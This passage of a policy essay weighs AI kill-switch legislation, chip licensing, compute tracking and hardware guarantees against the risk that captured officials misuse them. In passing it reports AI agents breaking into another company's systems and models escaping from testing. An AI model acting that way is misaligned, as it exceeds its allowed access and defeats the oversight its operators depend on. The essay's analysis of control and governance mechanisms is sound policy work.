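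The company might give up one customer rather than fight an emergency order, because losing the customer would cost far less than the fine for defying it. After a hearing, the Secretary can fine the company up to $20 million a day. The smallest companies the bill covers earn about $1.4 million a day from their AI system, so the fine could be almost 15 times that.

Nobody else in the government has to agree to the order. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but can ignore their advice, and the president can dismiss all three. The company has 60 days to challenge the order in court. The court has no deadline to rule, though nothing in the bill stops the judges from suspending the order while they consider the case. The newspaper would probably learn about the order, because the company must tell affected users where practicable. The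 public might not learn that the newspaper was affected, because the Secretary's report to Congress must identify the company and the actions ordered but need not name the user, and the bill sets no deadline for the report.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Lieu's office, gives their reasons. Lieu wants the federal government to have clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. According to the release, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. Moran says AI should keep advancing and people should keep the ability to control it. Mark Beall, whose AI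 Policy Network supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers who have them to release products sooner.

Lieu makes a good point about clear authority, because the government can already stop a model under older laws and the bill at least gives a court a standard to apply. But the bill would leave those laws in place, so a captor could use whichever power was more convenient. The bill would also reach any American's account, whereas export law mainly restricts foreigners.

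The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. A voter can want every company to have that capability without wanting a cabinet secretary to use it against one chosen customer. Congress could likewise keep the duty to build the capability while narrowing the power to order its use.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident occurred during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't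 define "other structured testing", so a secretary who wanted to protect a favoured company could accept the company's claim that an accident was part of a test and do nothing.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will chair the House Democratic caucus and have more say over the party's agenda.

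### California's condition

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that included a kill switch in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea in September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. A state agency then consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, from whom Ball took part of his plan for private regulators. The agency published its recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November, and the legislature would have to turn them into law.

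The report recommends that companies prepare plans for containing a dangerous model and have someone verify those plans. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown, and a court would review the order afterwards. The report also calls for layered containment and restrictions on particular users. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the state's reasons. They include dozens of incidents in which models escaped from testing, companies' efforts to have AI design its own successors, and what Newsom calls the federal government's "reckless failure" to oversee AI.

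*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's power under this plan would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This condition makes the plan harder to abuse than the House bill, under which the Secretary could act against a company that was already dealing with the problem. A Californian official who wanted to shut down a cooperative company would first have to provoke a refusal.

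An official might fairly easily obtain the refusal needed to justify a shutdown by demanding something unreasonable, such as the suspension of a critic's account. The legislature could make this harder by requiring an independent verifier to confirm that the system is dangerous and that the company's response is inadequate. California has already passed a law to set up verification organisations, so it would not have to invent a new kind of body.

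Legislators would also have to say what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises California's plan for leaving this unclear, along with the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal from November 2026 that would let officials stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Both leave officials to judge how much evidence is enough. A precise trigger, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server, would leave a captor less discretion. It would also miss dangers that nobody had thought to list, so a sensible law might allow a broader trigger with a much shorter time limit.

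Johnson notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president. Newsom leaves office in January, so a later governor would hold the power. That governor, or a president whose Secretary of Homeland Security held the federal switch, might face AI companies that had funded an opponent's campaign. The governor's orders would also affect people who cannot vote in California, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there and serve users worldwide.

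Congress may decide whether California can have this power. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors published a revised outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws. If that version and Lieu's bill both passed, California and the federal government could each hold a shutdown switch over the same company.

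### Licences for single chips

Unlike both of these plans, a lock inside the chip does not depend on the company obeying an order. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed operating licences for AI chips in data centres. It also proposed "verification", which lets another party check a user's claim about what a chip is doing. CNAS argued that neither requires secret monitoring or a back door.

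An operating licence could work as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its operator sends the number to a licensing authority.
2. The authority adds an allowance of work, signs the message with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature and starts counting down the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another licence.

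Because the random number is new each time, nobody can use a licence twice or copy it to another chip. A thief might instead try to cut out the lock, so designers could spread many small locks over the chip, each controlling an essential function such as addition. The thief would then have to disable most of them without breaking anything else.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes allowances measured in operations or memory transfers, which run out with use rather than on a set date. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second performs about 6 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. An allowance of that size would last two weeks if the chip were idle half the time. If the authority stopped renewing licences, the busiest chips would stop first. This suits a halt to large training runs because they keep their chips busy.

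A captor could also use the authority to spare a favoured company. Shortly before refusing everyone else's renewals, it could authorise that company's chips to do ten years' worth of work. A limit built into every chip on how much work a renewal can authorise would prevent this.

Some people want these licences because they are selective. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version to make smuggled chips useless, which requires an authority that can refuse some chips while licensing others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) classes operating licences as discretionary for this reason. They let an authority respond to things a chip cannot detect, such as a failed audit.

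A captured authority could refuse to license a university's chips because of something a professor had written. It could also leave the application unanswered until the allowance ran out, and a court would have no order to review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "controllable pause button" and envisions a national regulator or treaty body that sets the quotas and issues the licences. By the capture test, that body should at least have to publish every application and how long it took to answer each one, so outsiders could see whom it kept waiting.

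None of this is available yet. Engineers may need between 18 months and four years to develop secure locks, and it could take perhaps another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. Petrie's version would be quicker because it changes the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip, but firmware is easier to tamper with. For the next few years, any government that wants to stop an AI system remotely will have to send an order to a company.

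### One set of signatures for every chip

Buterin would stop tying the licence to a single chip. Once a week, three international bodies would each sign a message that every industrial AI chip in the world would accept. If any one body withheld its signature, all of the chips would stop, including those in its own country. Building the lock into hardware would also make it harder to grant the military exemptions that Buterin expects in any law.

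Even if every chip needs the same signatures, one army could be secretly exempted from a halt. All three bodies could sign in private and pass the signatures to that army's data centre. Buterin mentions an optional feature that would prevent this by making each chip require proof that the signatures have appeared on a public blockchain, a shared record anyone can read. Anyone else could then copy the signatures and restart their own chips. The feature should be compulsory, because without it the scheme gives much weaker protection against a captor who controls all three bodies.

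The chips would also need to track the date. Otherwise, someone could store a chip for a year and then use 52 old signatures to run it through a halt. Losing a single key would stop every chip until somebody replaced the key. Anyone who can replace keys can take over the scheme, so the power to replace them needs at least as much protection as the keys themselves.

Chips without the lock would keep running, whether a government had bought them before the scheme began or made them in secret. Buterin would use random inspections to find them. Missing even a few could leave their owner with a large share of the computing power that remained after a halt. For example, if an army had 2% of the world's computing power in unlocked chips and a halt cut the world's total by 95%, the army would have two-fifths of what was left.

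A weekly signature is also slow, because the current one might have six days left when a body decides to stop, and an escaped AI system could do a great deal in that time. Buterin's scheme suits a danger that builds over months, but a sudden one still requires a switch like those in the House bill or California's plan. The scheme also could not disable a smuggled chip, so governments that want to enforce export controls will probably prefer licences for individual chips, which create opportunities for abuse.

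### How many keyholders a captor needs

Simple arithmetic shows what extra keyholders can do. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10% chance of being under a captor's control, independently of the others. If any two can order a stop, the chance that captors can misuse the power is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

A single official, like the Secretary in the House bill, has a 10% chance of being a captor. If all three must agree, the chance that all of them are captors is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

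Buterin's chips need all three signatures to keep running, so anyone who captures one body can halt all the chips but cannot single anyone out. The chance that at least one body is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A captor who wanted dangerous training to continue through an emergency would need all three bodies, which has a 0.1% chance. If a stop instead required orders from all three, captors would have a 0.1% chance of being able to cause one and a 27.1% chance of being able to prevent one.

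A wrongful halt of everyone's chips could do enormous damage if hospitals and power companies relied on them. With two keyholders able to stop a chosen target, captors could misuse the power 2.8% of the time, about a tenth as often as under Buterin's rule. If captors always used the power they had, Buterin's rule would be safer only if a wrongful general halt did less than a tenth of the harm of a targeted one.

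Captors who could trigger a general halt would not always do so, though, because many would like to stop a rival but very few would gain from stopping themselves as well. If only one captor in twenty wanted a general halt, the chance of a wrongful one would fall from 27.1% to about 1.5%. The 2.8% figure is also too high in one respect, because two keyholders with different captors would have to agree on a target.

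Accidents are a stronger objection to requiring all three signatures. Suppose each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a strike, a cyberattack or a mistake. Three bodies have 156 deadlines a year, so the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. If any two signatures were enough to keep the chips running, the chance would be under 0.02%. Captors would then have a 2.8% chance of being able to force a halt and the same chance of being able to prevent one, but still nobody could use it selectively. That seems a better balance than Buterin's version.

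The same reasoning could improve the House bill. Suppose a secretary's order lapsed after two weeks unless a court extended it. There would still be a 10% chance of a captured secretary misusing the power for two weeks, but longer abuse would also require a captured court. If the court also had a 10% chance of capture, independent of the secretary's, the chance of both being captured would be 1%.

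Giving Washington and Sacramento separate switches has the opposite effect. If either could stop a company without the other's consent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of them was captured and a 1% chance that both were. This would better protect the public if one government refused to act, but it would also make companies more vulnerable to a shutdown ordered for bad reasons.

### When one captor gets all the keys

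These figures depend heavily on independence. Three international bodies might all rely on money from one powerful country, or use signing software with the same flaw. Suppose each keyholder's total risk stays at 10%, but some of it comes from a single event that captures all three together. If that event has probability c, each keyholder's separate risk in its absence is

q = (0.1 − c) / (1 − c),

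and the chance that all three are captured is c + (1 − c)q³.

| Chance of an event that captures all three | At least one captured | At least two captured | All three captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 25.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A 1% chance of a shared failure makes the capture of all three keyholders about 11 times as likely as it would be if they were independent. A 5% chance makes it about 50 times as likely, which leaves three keyholders only twice as safe as one. Adding more keyholders hardly helps. Nine independent keyholders would all be captured in one case in a billion, but if there is a 1% chance of an event that captures all nine, the risk can't fall below 1%.

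Correlation makes wrongful halts less likely under Buterin's scheme, because keyholders tend to be captured together instead of one at a time. But it weakens the scheme's best feature, since the chance that captors can block a necessary halt rises from 0.1% to 5.0% in the third row. His rule that at least one body must have no military ties is meant to reduce this risk, and using different software for each body would also help.

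The House bill is close to the bottom row. Congress could let two other officials, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, veto the Secretary's orders, but the same president appoints all three. A president who wanted to stop a particular company could dismiss anyone who objected. A judge with life tenure or an official from the other party would add much more protection than either of those two, even with less knowledge of AI.

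### How governments have used internet shutdowns

The 10% in these examples is an invented number. No government has had a dedicated AI kill switch long enough to leave a record, but many have used a similar power over the internet. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, by the digital-rights group Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest number so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar alone had at least 95, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*. The seven countries that The Wire lists as new in 2025 include democracies such as Lithuania and the United States.

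Armed conflict was the most common trigger for internet shutdowns in 2025, for the third year running, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns*. Governments usually give security as the reason. Access Now (2026), for example, describes widespread disruptions in Russia tied to alleged drone threats and to major political events. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, warns that governments increasingly cut access during protests, elections and crises (UN Geneva, 2026). In *Resilience and resistance* (2026), which covers 30 shutdowns in 15 African countries, Access Now accuses authorities of seeking power to influence elections.

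The timing fits a political motive but does not prove one. Violence is also most likely during protests and elections, so a government that honestly feared a riot might act at the same moment as one that feared losing. Fear of violence is harder to accept as the reason these shutdowns last so long, because few riots continue for as long as the 75 shutdowns, in 33 countries, that The Wire reports continued into 2026.

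The count has weaknesses. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) wrote the full report, *Rising repression meets global resistance*, for a coalition that campaigns against shutdowns. The coalition has grown from about 70 organisations in 2016 to more than 366, so better detection may explain part of the increase from 28 countries in 2016 to 52 in 2025. The rise from 304 to 313 shutdowns is too small to mean much. The figures include blocks on particular communication platforms as well as complete blackouts.

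Even so, more than a quarter of the world's countries used this power in a single year. Some of those uses were probably in good faith, so the figure does not measure capture. But compared with that figure, a 10% chance that any given keyholder will misuse an AI switch does not seem especially pessimistic, at least where courts are weak.

AI switches differ from internet shutdowns in some ways that favour the switches. Stopping a dangerous AI system might prevent a catastrophe, which cutting off a district's internet rarely does. Someone who loses access to one AI model can usually use another company's or download an open one, while people in a blacked-out district may have no other network. Many of the governments on Access Now's list also face weaker courts than the American government does.

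In other ways an AI switch would be easier to abuse. An internet blackout is hard to hide because engineers outside the country can see its traffic disappear, but nobody outside the company would notice the suspension of one AI account. Internet shutdowns are also expensive for the government that orders them, because shops, banks and tax offices in the area stop working too. Governments reduce that cost by limiting the area they shut down. India's shutdowns, for example, are almost all regional and often affect only particular districts (Internet Society, 2026). An order against a single AI user would cost the government almost nothing.

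A shutdown switch that cannot single out individual targets can still be abused if it leaves the people who control it unaffected. Governments have cut off whole regions, and a ministry that cuts off a distant province keeps its own connection. Buterin's scheme would discourage a captor only if the captor's own data centres stopped too, so exempting military chips would remove much of that protection.

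## Whether computing power can be tracked without watching its users

A government that wants to shut off one newspaper's AI must first find out which account or machines the newspaper uses. Officials could learn this from compute tracking, although its proponents intend it to show safety agencies who could train a dangerous model and export officials whether chips have reached a country that isn't allowed to have them. Tracking is harder to undo than a shutdown, even though it looks milder, because officials would still know who the users are after a court had lifted a shutdown order.

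*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual reasons for tracking chips instead of data or software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Officials can count chips and operations, and they can withhold chips from someone because chips are physical objects. A handful of companies also dominate several steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because they are easy to copy.

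### Five kinds of record

The simplest record is a registry of who owns each advanced chip. Cloud companies, which rent chips out, could also check their customers' identities, much as banks do. Location checks, which time a signal to the chip and back, are fairly coarse. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, half the distance light covers in that time. That rules out Shanghai but does not identify a building. Cloud companies could report how much compute each job used, and an inspector could examine the job itself to see what it was doing.

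Suppose an opposition newspaper rents eight chips for three weeks and uses an open-weight model to search a leaked archive of a ministry's emails.

| Record | What a safety body learns | What a hostile ministry could do to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners | Which companies own enough chips to train a frontier model | Little directly, because the newspaper owns no chips, but the ministry gets a list of its possible suppliers |
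| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents large clusters, and which parent company is behind them | Find the newspaper's supplier and press it to close the account |
| Location checks on chips | Whether chips are still in the country where their owner reported them | Little while the newspaper rents; if it bought a server, a precise check would give the police an address |
| Reports of compute used | Which jobs are large enough to be training a frontier model | Notice a surge in the newspaper's use and guess that a big story is coming |
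| Inspection of the job | Whether the job trains a forbidden kind of model | Learn that the newspaper has the emails, and perhaps who leaked them |

The records get more intrusive down the table, except that someone who rents chips has less to fear from a location check than from an identity check. The records also reveal more when combined. A usage report without the customer's name is fairly harmless until the same ministry gets the identity records. It would therefore help to leave customers' names with the cloud companies and make officials ask a court for each one.

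Misuse of these records would be very hard for outsiders to detect, because nothing visible happens when an official reads a file. A law could require the agency to log every search and send the log to an auditor the ministry doesn't appoint. Without a log, the newspaper might never learn why its supplier had dropped it.

A captor could also leave its own chips off the registry. Outsiders can check for this by comparing the registry's total with chip makers' reported sales. If chip makers report selling a million advanced chips in a country and the registry lists 900,000, the other 100,000 need an explanation. The registry's keeper can publish the total without exposing any owner, so this safeguard reduces privacy very little.

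### Leaving small users out

Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. The paper's 19 authors, who include Bengio, Hadfield and five people who worked at OpenAI, disagreed considerably about which kinds of tracking would be desirable. Of the guardrails they suggest, the most useful for the newspaper is to exempt small amounts of AI compute and all compute unrelated to AI.

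A chip that does 10^15 operations a second can do about 1.8 × 10^21 in three weeks, so the newspaper's eight chips can do at most 1.5 × 10^22 in that time. If companies had to report only jobs above 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, the newspaper's job would be almost 700 times too small to report, and no official would have a record of its work to misuse.

This protection will probably shrink. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress as a limit on governing compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a threshold that kept pace would fall to the newspaper's eight chips in about six years. Some dangerous specialised models already need little compute. A safety agency will therefore have honest reasons to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction will add more ordinary users to its records.

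The paper also recommends reviewing the list of controlled technologies periodically, and using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. Both would slow the spread of tracking. Its other recommendations are research into privacy-preserving technology and "substantive and procedural safeguards", such as limits on what officials may do with a record, though these limits last only as long as the law that imposes them.

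### What became of earlier records

The 1940 United States census recorded people's race and birthplace under a legal promise of confidentiality. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau drew up tables of how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each area, in some cities block by block. The Army used these tables to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government imprisoned about 120,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and many lost their homes and businesses.

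Those tables contained no names. But in March 1942 Congress suspended the promise of confidentiality, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947, and in 1988 it apologised for the imprisonment and approved $20,000 for each survivor. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published the evidence that the bureau had disclosed names only in 2007.

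How much the census contributed is unclear. The Army had other sources and could probably have found most of these people anyway, though in its own report it called the census its most important source before the removal. The case shows that a table without names can help a government find people who live close together. A published count of rented AI chips in each town could likewise point to a small town's only newspaper. Congress also suspended a promise that people had relied on when they answered the census, less than four months after the attack.

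In the Greek case that Schneier mentioned, the dormant feature was software for police wiretaps that came with Vodafone Greece's equipment. From about the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics until March 2005, someone used it to listen to around 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several of his ministers, journalists and activists. Vodafone removed the intruders' software before the police could trace them, and a Greek regulator later fined the company €76 million. No court has convicted anyone. The surveillance capacity that Bostrom suggested building early and leaving mostly unused could be misused in the same way.

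In 2024, American officials found that a group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into US phone and internet companies. By the end of that year, they had identified at least nine. The officials said the group worked for the Chinese government, which denied it. The intruders took records of calls by more than a million people, mostly around Washington, and targeted phones used by both main presidential campaigns. They also got into systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign spy service could use a list of those wiretaps to work out which of its agents the FBI was watching.

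Officials responded by advising people to use encrypted messaging apps, though the FBI had complained about such encryption for years. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks against intruders. It withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership, which said the commission had misread the law.

Fifteen security experts, including Schneier, had made the general argument in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). When police forces sought guaranteed access to encrypted messages, the experts answered that companies would have to keep keys they would normally delete as good practice, that the extra complexity would create new flaws, and that a store of keys would attract attackers. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that granted it to one would struggle to refuse others.

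This argument applies fully to inspecting jobs, because an inspector needs some way to read users' work. It applies only partly to a registry or a location check, because neither requires anyone to weaken encryption. But any central record will attract thieves, so the advice to delete data still applies. An agency that checks chips every day could record that each chip was in a permitted country and delete the measurements. Anyone who captured the system a year later would then find much less to use.

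### What Washington and Nvidia are building

The main tracking bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), is about the location of exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with seven cosponsors, including Ted Lieu, who later wrote the kill switch bill. Its supporters want to stop the smuggling of American chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has found the smuggling almost impossible to stop because it has so few resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

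The committee's version of the bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including a location signal and periodic visits to the buyer. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the timetable as too slow, since stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the bill passes. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill allows the department to record every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it. Rehman argues that these records could later help to verify a treaty.

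Compiling a full list of foreign users would strengthen the protection, but the list would be the most dangerous record the bill creates. It would be valuable to an intruder like Salt Typhoon and to an American official who wanted to pressure a particular foreign company. If the department keeps the list, it should at least exclude small buyers and delete old entries.

The bill limits what a captor would gain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism that limits where a chip will work. An official could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but couldn't use the same mechanism to turn it off.

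Some of the bill's supporters want to go further. Before it was introduced, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, wanted rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster now plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Foster has been open about this aim from the start, but anyone judging the present bill should allow for a real chance that a tracking system will become a shutdown system within a few years.

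The industry's main technical objection is now much weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Congress may pass the bill soon. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it and two other measures against China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and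 national security* (2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott at a hearing the same day he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

Scott is worried about remote access as well as smuggling. In the opening statement printed by Hendrix (2026) in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers use chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A location check cannot catch this because the chips are where they should be, so officials have to know who the customer is.

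The government had already acted on this in November. Under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo. To comply, cloud companies outside the United States will have to find out who their larger customers are and who owns them. A small newspaper's use should not count as "significant", but officials have some discretion in deciding what does.

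How the government made this rule also matters for capture. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau did not write. This shows that people outside an agency can decide how the agency will use its records, although here the government was open about it and the other departments may have had good reasons to step in. Fixed terms for the agency's own officials would therefore not be enough to protect the records.

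Nvidia has also changed its position on tracking. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already in the chips, but that does not mean they send data to Washington, and the regulator's statement gave no evidence that any chip had done so.

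NVIDIA answered in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip for which the government would have kept copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and buyers didn't trust it. The statement accepts tools like a phone's "find my phone" feature, on the grounds that they are optional and the user controls them.

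On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where chips are, to help prevent smuggling. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) and estimates their location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It is software and not a kill switch, so Nvidia has not broken its word about those. But the tool is no longer optional for these companies, and Nvidia's own statement gave optional use as one of the two things that made such tools acceptable. If the opposition newspaper rented its chips from a small cloud company in Malaysia, Nvidia would now know where the chips were and the cloud company would know who was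 using them.

### How a chip could vouch for a job

Location and identity checks reveal little about what a job does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and two companion papers, which the British government's research agency ARIA commissioned, propose a way to check that without showing the job to an inspector. The design, known as FlexHEG, would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor.
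2. The guarantee processor watches the chip's instructions and the data going in and out.
3. It compares what it measures with a set of rules, such as a limit on operations or on the size of the training data.
4. It sends out a signed statement that the job kept to the rules. The data and the model stay inside.

A large job runs on thousands of chips at once, so the processors also have to provide guarantees about the whole group. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes encrypted connections between the chips for this purpose. It covers both building the processor into new chips and adding it to existing hardware, perhaps by adapting the part that already handles traffic between chips. Under this scheme, a safety body could learn that the newspaper's job was too small to matter without learning anything about the emails.

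Cryptographers have another way to keep a job private. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. Ben puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million.

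A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. Anna can always see whether Ben swapped the balls.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the prover has almost no chance of convincing anyone.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier sees nothing that he could not have produced alone. Ben already knew whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written down Anna's correct answers himself.

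A company would first publish a commitment, which is a short code calculated from an AI job's log. The code wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if the company changed them later. The company would then prove a statement about the log, for example that the operations it records total fewer than 10^25. The safety body would learn that the total was below the limit, but not the total itself, the data or the model.

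The proof cannot establish that the log describes what the chips really did. That requires separate evidence, which a sealed processor could help provide. Proving even a small model's calculations this way has also taken far more computing than the calculations themselves, so proving a whole frontier training run is not yet practical for developers.

A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't protect customers when the answer itself is revealing. A ministry that could demand proofs of any statement might ask every customer to prove that its job had not used a particular leaked email. A newspaper that had used the email could not do so, and the ministry would identify it without seeing a single file. A series of innocent-looking questions can also identify a customer. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possible customers, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick one out of a million.

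### Who may change the rules on the chip

FlexHEG's privacy therefore depends on who writes the rules. The guarantee processor has access to everything the chip does, and only the rules keep that information inside the enclosure. A captor who could change them might make every chip report which documents a customer is reading, instead of just "below the limit".

The chips need some way to accept new rules, because algorithms improve and engineers find mistakes. The FlexHEG paper on international security proposes that several states approve changes together. Suppose there are nine keyholders and seven must approve any change. A captor would need to control seven to add surveillance, which is a good deal of protection, but only three to block a necessary repair.

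Changes that let the chip report more could require all nine signatures, and other changes only five. Five captured keyholders could then weaken the safety rules, perhaps to help their own governments' AI programmes, but could not use the chips to spy. This makes sense if people fear surveillance more than a lapse in safety. A stricter alternative is to fix in the hardware what a chip can report, so that no number of signatures could add to it. Governments would then need new chips to check for any danger the designers had missed.

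Keyholders should also have to publish each change in full, weeks before it takes effect. Independent engineers could check that a supposed repair did nothing else, and customers who disliked a new rule could take their work elsewhere. Urgent security repairs could not wait that long, so they would need a separate process with an audit soon afterwards.

Nobody can buy a chip like this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the devices conceptual and describes what they could do "if realized". Engineers still have to build an enclosure that can withstand a hostile state, and then persuade rival governments that it contains nothing else. China's questions about the H20 suggest how hard that would be, since Nvidia's assurances did not settle them. Buyers would need to be able to study the design and test randomly chosen chips.

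Until then, governments can protect privacy mainly by collecting less. They could keep a registry of large chip owners, leave the names of small cloud customers with the cloud companies, and check only which country a chip is in. A safety body with those records could find most of the places where somemight train a frontier model. It would miss a dangerous model that needed only a few chips. Against such models it would have to rely on the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

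## Whether legal limits on licensing hold against the government that issues the licences

An agency with a registry of chip owners can see who could train a frontier model. If it also issues licences, it can decide whether and when the public may use that model. China has had a formal licensing system for AI services since 2023, and in 2026 the US government acquired something close to one without passing a law.

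### How approval gives an official power

Most proposals for AI licences borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call its method approval regulation. It combines two powers:

1. The regulator makes a company test its product before taking the next step, such as putting it on sale.
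2. The regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step.

The regulator's power to grant permission and its power to set testing rules strengthen each other. Companies follow the testing rules because they need permission, and the regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to decide. It usually wants more evidence than a company would gather for itself, so most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision.

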